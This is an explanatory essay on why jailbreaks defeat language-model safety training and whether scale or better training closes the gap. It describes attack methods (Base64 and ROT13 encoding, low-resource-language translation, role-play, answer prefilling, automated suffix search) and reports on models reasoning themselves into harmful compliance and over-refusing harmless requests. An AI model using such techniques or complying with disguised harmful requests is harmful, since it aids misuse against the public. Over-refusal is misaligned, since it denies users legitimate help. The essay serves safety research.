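# Is the gap between AI capabilities and safety training temporary or structural?

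## What is mismatched generalization, and why did the 2023 paper say scale would not cure it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and code, which gives it most of its knowledge and general abilities. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. This later phase includes safety training, in which developers use written examples and human feedback to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a bomb.

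A jailbreak changes the wording, format or surrounding story of a harmful request, but not its aim, so that a model does what its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks have circulated since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and still work on some systems. When the research organisation FAR.AI tried widely available jailbreaks on leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some models resisted the families of attack tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

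Whether this weakness is temporary or structural depends a good deal on why jailbreaks work. The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It proposes two causes.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers want a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but a request can create competing objectives by making safety conflict with one of the other two, for instance by restricting the form of the answer in ways that leave little room for a refusal. A model strongly trained to follow instructions may then comply with the restrictions and give the harmful answer.

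Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training fails to carry over to a kind of input that the model can handle. Pretraining text contains rare languages, ciphers, file formats and imitations of many writing styles, and the model learns to work with many of these. Safety training covers far fewer, so the model may be able to carry out a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

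Mismatched generalization occurs when a request never triggers the model's tendency to refuse, whereas with competing objectives the request triggers it but another aim outweighs it. A developer would treat mismatched generalization by widening what safety training covers, and competing objectives by changing what training rewards.

Models with public training data give some idea of the imbalance. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 2.15 million prompts for the main fine-tuning stage of the instruction-following version. About 110,000 of them, or 5%, are safety prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for all the training in this later phase, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

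In principle, 110,000 examples could teach a rule that holds everywhere, but in this family they apparently did not. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B on 200 harmful requests. The model complied with none of the English originals, but with 13.7% of the versions in dozens of other languages. Two other open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and change), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, complied with only 0.4% of the translations. GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% of the harmless requests in the same test, so some of its safety may be over-caution, but Qwen3.5-27B refused just 3.5%. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English than in translation (13.0% against 5.3%), the reverse of what one would expect from mismatched generalization.

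### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, collecting the answers in April and May 2023. All three models are long obsolete, so the numbers are out of date, but the logic of the design still matters. The researchers built most of the attacks from their two hypotheses, reasoning that if the causes were real, attacks aimed at them should work.

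The researchers used two sets of harmful prompts. The first had 32 prompts, including all 16 examples from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The developers demonstrably knew about these requests. The second set had 317 prompts generated by GPT-4, which the researchers did not look at until they had finished collecting data. They kept only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. They then labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, an unsafe answer or unclear.

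Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to one of the 32 prompts and Claude v1.3 to none. For every model and every prompt, at least one attack in the collection worked. The researchers ran only the three strongest attacks on the 317 held-out prompts, and at least one of those worked on 96% of prompts for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

Control experiments lend some support to the paper's explanation of why the attacks work. One attack gave GPT-4 wording rules that discouraged refusal, and 25% of the answers were unsafe. When the researchers reversed the rules but kept the rest of the format, the figure fell to zero, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text around the request. The most successful attacks combined several tricks, some aimed at competing objectives and some at mismatched generalization, so their success rates can't show how much each cause contributed.

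The clearest example of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing data, such as email attachments, as letters, digits and a few symbols. The researchers encoded the harmful requests in Base64 and asked for the answers in Base64 too.

| Model, spring 2023 | Refused | Unsafe answer | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 56% | 38% | 6% |

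GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the Base64-encoded requests, so it gave only one unsafe answer in 32. GPT-4 could read them and gave 11. GPT-4 still refused two thirds of the requests, so its safety training did carry over to Base64 to a fair extent, but less well than its ability to read the code.

Other attacks became less effective. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% for GPT-4, and another fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 was more resistant to old attacks but more vulnerable to new ones, so Wei and colleagues wrote that scale can shift the attack surface as well as add to it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI had also worked on GPT-4's safety training and reported that the model answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

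Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and the researchers reported that every role-play attack failed on it. Their results table, however, shows that one attack combining role-play with other tricks worked on 9% of prompts. The model even refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when the question was placed inside some of the role-play attacks, which suggests that it had learned to react to the role-play format more than to the harm. Yet other kinds of attack got through on every one of the 32 prompts. The researchers concluded that targeted training, meaning training against a particular known attack, is not enough.

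### The argument about scale

In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued that larger models trained on more data would still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, though it was natural at the time to hope otherwise. They made a separate argument for each cause of the vulnerability.

For competing objectives, they located the root of the trouble in the quantity that training maximises, which neither the size of the model nor the size of the dataset changes. Their example was InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method they took GPT-4 to follow. In simplified form, its training maximises

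reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where human preferences, including preferences for harmless answers, determine the reward, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Even during safety training, then, the model gives up some reward in order to stay close to what it was before. A larger model trained on the same formula faces the same trade-off. The researchers suggested that a full solution might have to bring human values into pretraining itself, and developers of training methods are still exploring neighbouring ideas: *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes experiments that put safety data into a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

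This half of the argument seems weaker. The formula shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it will be in more capable models. Those models might find answers that do well on all the terms at once, and the conflict would then remain in the formula but matter less and less in practice.

As developers scale a model up, it gains abilities, often ones that nobody predicted, and each one gives users another way to phrase a harmful request. More pretraining data adds abilities, but nothing guarantees that safety training will generalize as far as they do. So if developers scale the model without broadening its safety training, more of its abilities will fall outside what that training covers. The Base64 result had already shown this problem, and the researchers guessed that it might recur with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13,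 but they thought GPT-5 might.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" predicted that the attack surface would grow combinatorially, because attackers can combine techniques. Ten independent ways of disguising a request yield 1,023 combinations, and twenty yield more than a million. Most of these will be useless, but a developer who trains against attacks one at a time clearly won't get through them all.

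The researchers therefore called for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Suppose a developer puts a small filter in front of a powerful model. If the model can decode Base64 and the filter can't, an encoded request gets through. Human reviewers have a similar problem with material they can't easily read, and the researchers expected this problem to worsen as models became able to hide messages inside innocent-looking text. A safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones, could in principle provide parity if it can read whatever the main model can.

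The claim is mostly conditional. Wei and colleagues wrote about existing methods and about scaling "alone". They said that scale can exacerbate the mismatch, which holds when safety training fails to broaden along with the model's capabilities. They also called for parity between safety and capabilities, which would make little sense if they thought safety training could not broaden. Their closing remarks go further, describing vulnerabilities that "cannot be fixed by more data and scale", but those remarks are also about the current way of doing safety training.

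The researchers also acknowledged that their evidence on causes was limited. GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary, so they could not inspect the safety data or retrain a model with one part of its training removed. They showed that attacks based on the two hypotheses worked, but this is indirect confirmation, since an attack can succeed for reasons its designer didn't have in mind. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still described the two causes as "a prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

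### What "temporary" and "structural" mean

A safety gap could come from how developers currently train models or from something about safety itself. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked which is true of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They proved that in a simple class of control problems, the best way to act can change more sharply from one task to the next when the agent must also withstand disturbances. Sharper changes are harder to learn from a limited set of examples. In their experiments, which included a simulated drone and a language model working with customer records, agents imitated a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble applying the safe behaviour to new tasks.

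The proof doesn't cover refusing harmful requests, which is a different problem from flying a drone safely. But it does illustrate one possible inherent cause, which is that safe behaviour may be more complicated to learn.

For jailbreaks, the gap is temporary if ordinary improvements in models and training close it. It is structural if it exists because models learn their abilities from a very broad range of data and their refusals from much less, as Wei and colleagues described. A structural gap need not be permanent, because developers could change that arrangement.

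Jailbreaks could become less successful overall under either view, since developers patch known attacks in both cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that their success rate had fallen but was still "relatively high", and described a continuing contest between developers and attackers. The two views differ over new abilities. If the gap is temporary, safety coverage catches up as models or training improve. A model that learns to handle a new language or format should soon refuse harmful requests in it, and eventually models should do so from the start. If the gap is structural, each new ability allows harmful requests that safety training doesn't cover, however well developers have defended the older abilities, and this continues for as long as models learn safety more narrowly than capability.

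## Does the gap narrow or widen as models become more capable?

If ordinary progress closes the gap, larger models should become harder to jailbreak even when their developers give safety no special attention. Wei and colleagues couldn't test this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the two models differed in safety training as well as scale. A cleaner test is to run the same attacks on a family of models that differ mainly in size.

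### Size without extra safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two families of open-weight models. The Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the Qwen2.5 models they used have 500 million to 14 billion.

Most of the tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Even a tiny model can do these well, so the researchers could compare models of very different sizes fairly. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. In the stronger attacks, an automatic search chose the tokens. An attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

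Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On a task that involved judging whether one word was longer than another, size made no visible difference.

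None of these classifiers had any safety training. Howe and colleagues also ran one test much closer to jailbreaking, putting harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and the larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers think this is because the chat models did have safety training, and larger models learn more from it.

Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more.

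The most relevant result on mismatched generalization is that larger models were better at resisting attacks that differed from those in training, but only when the difference was small. The researchers trained Pythia models to resist adversarial strings at the end of a text, then tested them with the string in other positions. When the string was 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones benefited less from their training. When it was at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it.

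Howe and colleagues also trained Pythia models on the spam task and measured how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep that success rate with less than double the computing power, so attackers gain if both sides double theirs. But this advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, sufficiently large models will eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers present it as a possibility.

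### When the target is more capable than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to imitate people who try to talk a model into something. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers followed four published methods that rely on human-like tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

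The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success correlated most strongly with scores in the social sciences, which may mean that attacking well depends partly on understanding people. A target's vulnerability fell gradually as its score approached the strongest attacker's, then rapidly once its score was higher.

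To make predictions, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between attacker and target as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For each target, they fitted a straight line between this gap and the logit of the attack success rate. The median line was

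logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

On this line, an attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The researchers assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a future model that scores 95%, the formula gives this person a success rate of about 11%.

This is probably the best evidence that the gap could narrow as a by-product of progress, but it has a large confounder. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may also have put more work into safety. Panfilov and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of capability from that of safety work, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for safety training. Safety work seems to matter a lot. Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers suspect the cause was over-cautious training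 for the Llama 2 models and adversarial training for the small Llama 3 model. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

An exam score is also a crude proxy for a human attacker. People learn from each attempt and reuse exploits that worked on other requests, which the four automated methods do much less.

Even if people do lose ground, they can get a strong open-weight model to attack for them. These models are catching up with closed ones in at least some areas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. A company's deployed model can therefore become easier to attack, even if it hasn't changed, when someone releases a model that is better at attacking.

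### Languages and codes

A model can get better at refusing harmful requests on average while some unusual formats still get past its safety training. Translation offers a fairly direct check, because developers have known since 2023 that it can work. That year Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text to train on, such as Zulu. They reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that the model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but that 79% worked in at least one of the low-resource languages.

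The 2026 tests by Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that safety training can now generalize across languages, though it did so much better in Qwen3.5-27B than in Olmo 3.1. These results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because the two studies used different requests and counted success differently. An average over dozens of languages could also hide failures in the rarest ones.

Greater capability puts defenders at a disadvantage against jailbreaks that use codes such as Base64. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Benchmark performance fell by an average of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for its much stronger Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. These losses measure how useful the answers are after a jailbreak works, and are little evidence of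 how often jailbreaks work. Still, weak models had some accidental protection, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read Base64, and that protection disappears as models improve.

### What government testers found

The longest public record of expert attacks on leading models comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

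In some cases, jailbreaks have become much harder to find. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. The testers often found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful help, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. The times are also for whole systems, including any monitors around the model, so they can't show how much more the model's own safety training now covers.

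UK AISI found no strong evidence that more capable models resist attacks better without additional safeguards. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. It added that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't. Wei and colleagues called for safety-capability parity because of this problem.

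This is hard to reconcile with the results of Panfilov and colleagues, whose curve fitted their targets closely (R² = 0.83) once they left out the four unusual Llama models. The attackers probably explain part of the difference. Panfilov's team used language models that scored below the best targets, whereas the competition attacks came from people, who may still be better than models at this skill. The range of targets may matter too. Panfilov's team included some very weak models, and among models that are all fairly strong, differences in safety work could easily outweigh the effect of capability.

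More recent tests mostly support the institute's view that effort matters, but effort has not eliminated universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Yet the security company Penligent reports that, according to the model's system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks, and UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

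OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques. Comparisons of this kind can favor the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests came from attackers that were trying to break earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates, which suggests that it learned something broader than a list of known attacks.

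The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is UK AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

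When CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, it never refused. This looks like mismatched generalization, where a model refuses harmful written requests but not harmful agent tasks, but the developer may never have wanted the model to refuse these tasks. Security researchers build exploits for legitimate reasons, and the tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, while CAISI's written requests did. Either way, people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

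### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Some researchers see jailbreaks as a small instance of a much larger problem. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment (its tendency to pursue the goals its designers intended). He expected that some AI system would eventually become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, and that its alignment, which had looked fine until then, would fail to carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

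Soares argued that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because the lessons share a simple underlying structure. Training on almost any difficult task therefore pulls a system towards general competence. But competence can serve any goal, and he saw no comparably strong pull towards the goals that designers want. His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more genes, but the humans it produced don't aim to do that, and many use contraception.

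Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued against the analogy between human evolution and AI training in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and basic drives, and each person learned nearly everything else within a lifetime. For most of history, much of that knowledge died with the person. Once people could pass on more of it through culture, human abilities grew far faster than evolution could respond. AI developers already train models on the products of human culture and adjust their behaviour directly. Pope therefore saw no reason to expect the same kind of jump, although he allowed that AI systems might speed up progress by doing AI research themselves.

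If Pope is right, evolution gives Soares no support, but that doesn't show that training moves systems towards good goals. Another critic, the researcher Beren Millidge, argued in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, most people can tell that a cure for cancer would be good, but very few could find one. Human writing also contains a lot of information about what people value, so a model should learn human values well early in training.

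Soares could accept nearly all of this, because he doubts that a system which understands human values will act on them. Jailbreaks seem to bear on that question. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if alignment generalizes easily, it should do so for the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. This rule is simple and common in human writing, and developers have reinforced it for years. Yet a model may refuse a request and then comply when someone translates or reformats it, even though it apparently still knows that the request is harmful. The essay concludes that the model learned narrow habits that produce refusals in training, and calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model trained to behave well has learned a different objective from the intended one.

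In the comments, one reader objected that someone who is fooled into doing harm can still have good values. Another replied that jailbreaks don't generally work by deceiving the model. That seems right for translations and codes, which change only the form of a request. But many jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, and someone argued in another comment that these work only because the model has some moral sense to appeal to. Another objection was that a language model can play many characters, and that some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a different one. The author answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe.

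Format-based jailbreaks fit half of Soares's pattern, since the model's ability carries over to the new format and its restraint does not. But Soares was worried about a system that competently pursues its own goals, whereas a jailbroken model typically does what its user wants. Its failure to refuse is weak evidence that it has goals of its own. Restraint also sometimes carries over, as it did for GPT-4 on most of the Base64 requests.

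The essay's author argues that even an end to jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken developers years of trial and error. Developers have been able to keep trying because each failure so far has left them able to correct it. Soares feared that a system that had made the sharp left turn would be powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

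## Can better training make safety reach as far as capability?

Wei and colleagues argued that training against particular attacks isn't enough. Since 2023, several research groups have instead tried to change how a model learns to refuse, so that its refusals carry over to attacks it wasn't trained on. They started from different ideas about what ordinary safety training gets wrong.

### Safety training that only reaches the first words

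A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used these probabilities to find out which parts of an answer safety training affects. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and compared safety-trained models with their base models (the versions that had only been through pretraining). At each position k of the harmful answer they calculated

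difference at k = D_KL( π_safe(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

where x is the request, y_<k is the harmful answer up to that point, and π stands for a model's probabilities for the next token. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart.

For both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the safety-trained model differed greatly from the base model over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Once the answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

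The probability of a whole harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

Training can bring this to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. The model then looks safe until something gets it past the first token. Some attackers write the opening of the model's answer themselves, which some developers allow. When Qi and colleagues supplied more and more of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Other attackers search for text that makes a cooperative opening likely, or sample many answers until one doesn't start with a refusal. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that asking for the answer in Base64 made their Base64 attack stronger, which they took as a sign that the opening of an answer guides whether the model refuses.

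Models probably learn this shortcut because it is easy. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with an apology and a refusal. Pretraining had already taught it that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help. Ordinary safety training also does little to teach a model more than this. Human-written examples don't start helping and then refuse mid-sentence, and a model that opens every answer with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

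Qi and colleagues therefore constructed such examples. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut the answers off after up to 100 tokens, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse from there. Half the time they left out the harmful opening, so the model also practised refusing at the start. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
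|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding automatically optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. If a few hundred examples can do this much, shallowness looks more like a flaw in the training method than a lasting limit. A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), supports this view. Its staged training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, and most of that advantage persisted well into the answer.

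The remedy gives a model more chances to refuse after a bad start, but it doesn't necessarily help the model recognize more kinds of harmful requests. None of the attacks in the table used a new language or cipher. A model that fails to treat an encoded request as harmful at the first token could fail at the fiftieth for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that models already have the knowledge they would need. Experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal state at that point. This state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly clearly as the answer went on, though the signal was much weaker at ordinary words. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) likewise attributes failures on unfamiliar attacks to refusal training that doesn't reliably bring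 out what the model knows about safety. If that is right, getting models to use this knowledge matters more than adding to it.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

One way to do this is to let the model think first. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method for the company's o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI blamed many jailbreaks on two features of earlier training: models had to answer instantly, and they had to guess the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The new method teaches the text of the rules directly:

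1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They show this model a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided.
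4. They use reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that knows the rules rewards good answers.

People write the rules but don't have to write or label the answers. Melody Guan and her colleagues, who developed the method, thought this would help safety training keep up with capabilities, because fewer people are qualified to label answers as models become more expert.

Reasoning before answering may help with mismatched generalization, because the model can translate an unusual request into a familiar form before deciding what to do. OpenAI's main example is a request in ROT13, the cipher that Wei and colleagues guessed might cause trouble for GPT-5. The attack relies on the model's ability to read ROT13, and the o1 model uses that same ability in its chain of thought to decode the request. It then identifies the user's attempt to trick it, works through the policy and refuses.

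OpenAI chose this example, but it also reports broader evidence. The o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Guan and her colleagues also found that safety training that used only plain English data carried over to other languages and to encoded text.

English-only training without this kind of reasoning seems to do worse. In controlled experiments, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found that teaching models to prefer safe answers in English didn't make them safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Multilingual data did improve safety, without reducing general performance. But training in more languages doesn't always make models safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises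 Safety* found that training smaller models on a larger model's refusals made all of them easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Much of the damage came from refusals in borderline cases.

Reasoning about safety also helps only if the model does it. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that o1 didn't consider safety on every request, and that this was a bigger problem when the request came in mathematical notation. This is mismatched generalization again, but it happens before the reasoning starts. The model can reason its way to a refusal, but an unusual format may keep it from considering safety.

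Small models trained to imitate a larger model's safety reasoning keep some of their old unsafe behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the reasoning of larger ones. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. When the answers were unsafe, the model's internal states were closer to those it had before the training. Choosing the answer whose internal states were furthest from the earlier ones reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but somewhat lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The old behaviour therefore remained after the training, at least in models with no more than 14 billion parameters that had learned their safety reasoning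 from larger models.

Critics of deliberative alignment mostly accepted that it worked on existing jailbreaks. Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks against models trained without it, and he expected new ones to target the chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raised the worry that a smarter model might learn to write reasoning its graders approve without being guided by it. The training offers some protection against this, because developers select for good reasoning only during fine-tuning, not during reinforcement learning.

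OpenAI's later system cards support both the optimism and Zvi's warning. GPT-6 Astra held up well against an unfamiliar attacker, but UK AISI had repeatedly broken its predecessor, GPT-5.6.

### When reasoning undermines refusal

Reasoning can also work against safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, using no harmful material. Given 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it.

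In many cases, the models reasoned their way into giving harmful answers. When asked how to steal customers' card details, one model first reasoned that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional, and went on to help. Yong and Bach found this kind of reasoning in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, which leaves many harmful answers without such a justification.

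The models could still recognize harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them to label the requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. Measurements of one model's internal states suggested that the training had made it more likely to comply with requests in general, and that the excuses weakened its internal signal that a request was harmful. When the researchers strengthened that signal after an excuse, the model became more likely to refuse.

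A purely capability-focused stage of training undid most of the earlier safety training, but adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model brought refusals back above 95% on safety benchmarks, and the model still reasoned well. The loss looks like strong evidence for a structural gap, but repairing it took little data. Developers therefore need to renew safety training whenever they add a capability, though the amount doesn't have to grow in proportion.

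### Changing the model's internal states

The methods so far train a model's words. In 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, which train its representations, the patterns of internal activity from which the words come. When the model starts to represent harmful content, the training pushes it into a different state from which it can't continue sensibly. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two terms:

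loss = a × max(0, cos(r_old(harmful), r_new(harmful))) + b × ‖r_old(benign) − r_new(benign)‖

Here r_old and r_new are the representations before and after training. The cosine measures whether two representations point in the same direction, so the first term falls to zero once the new representation of harmful content is at right angles to the old one. The second term keeps the representations of benign content where they were. During training, the weight gradually shifts from a to b.

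In principle, circuit breakers should work whatever form a request takes. To answer a harmful request written in Zulu, in Base64 or as a story, the model presumably has to represent the harmful content at some point, and the circuit breaker acts on that representation. But if the model represents the same content differently when it works in a cipher, training on English examples may miss it, and mismatched generalization would recur inside the network. Later testers often got past circuit breakers, particularly when they designed their attacks around the defence or spread a request over several turns.

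### Direct tests of transfer in 2026

OpenAI now acknowledges that as people use AI for more things, it gets harder to train a model for every situation it will encounter. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether training on some situations carries over to others, and their results differ.

In May, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to teach models that the wrapping around a request shouldn't matter. They used two copies of a model. The teacher, which never changes, sees a plain harmful request, which it already refuses. The student sees the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the method compares

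log P_student(token | jailbreak) − log P_teacher(token | plain request)

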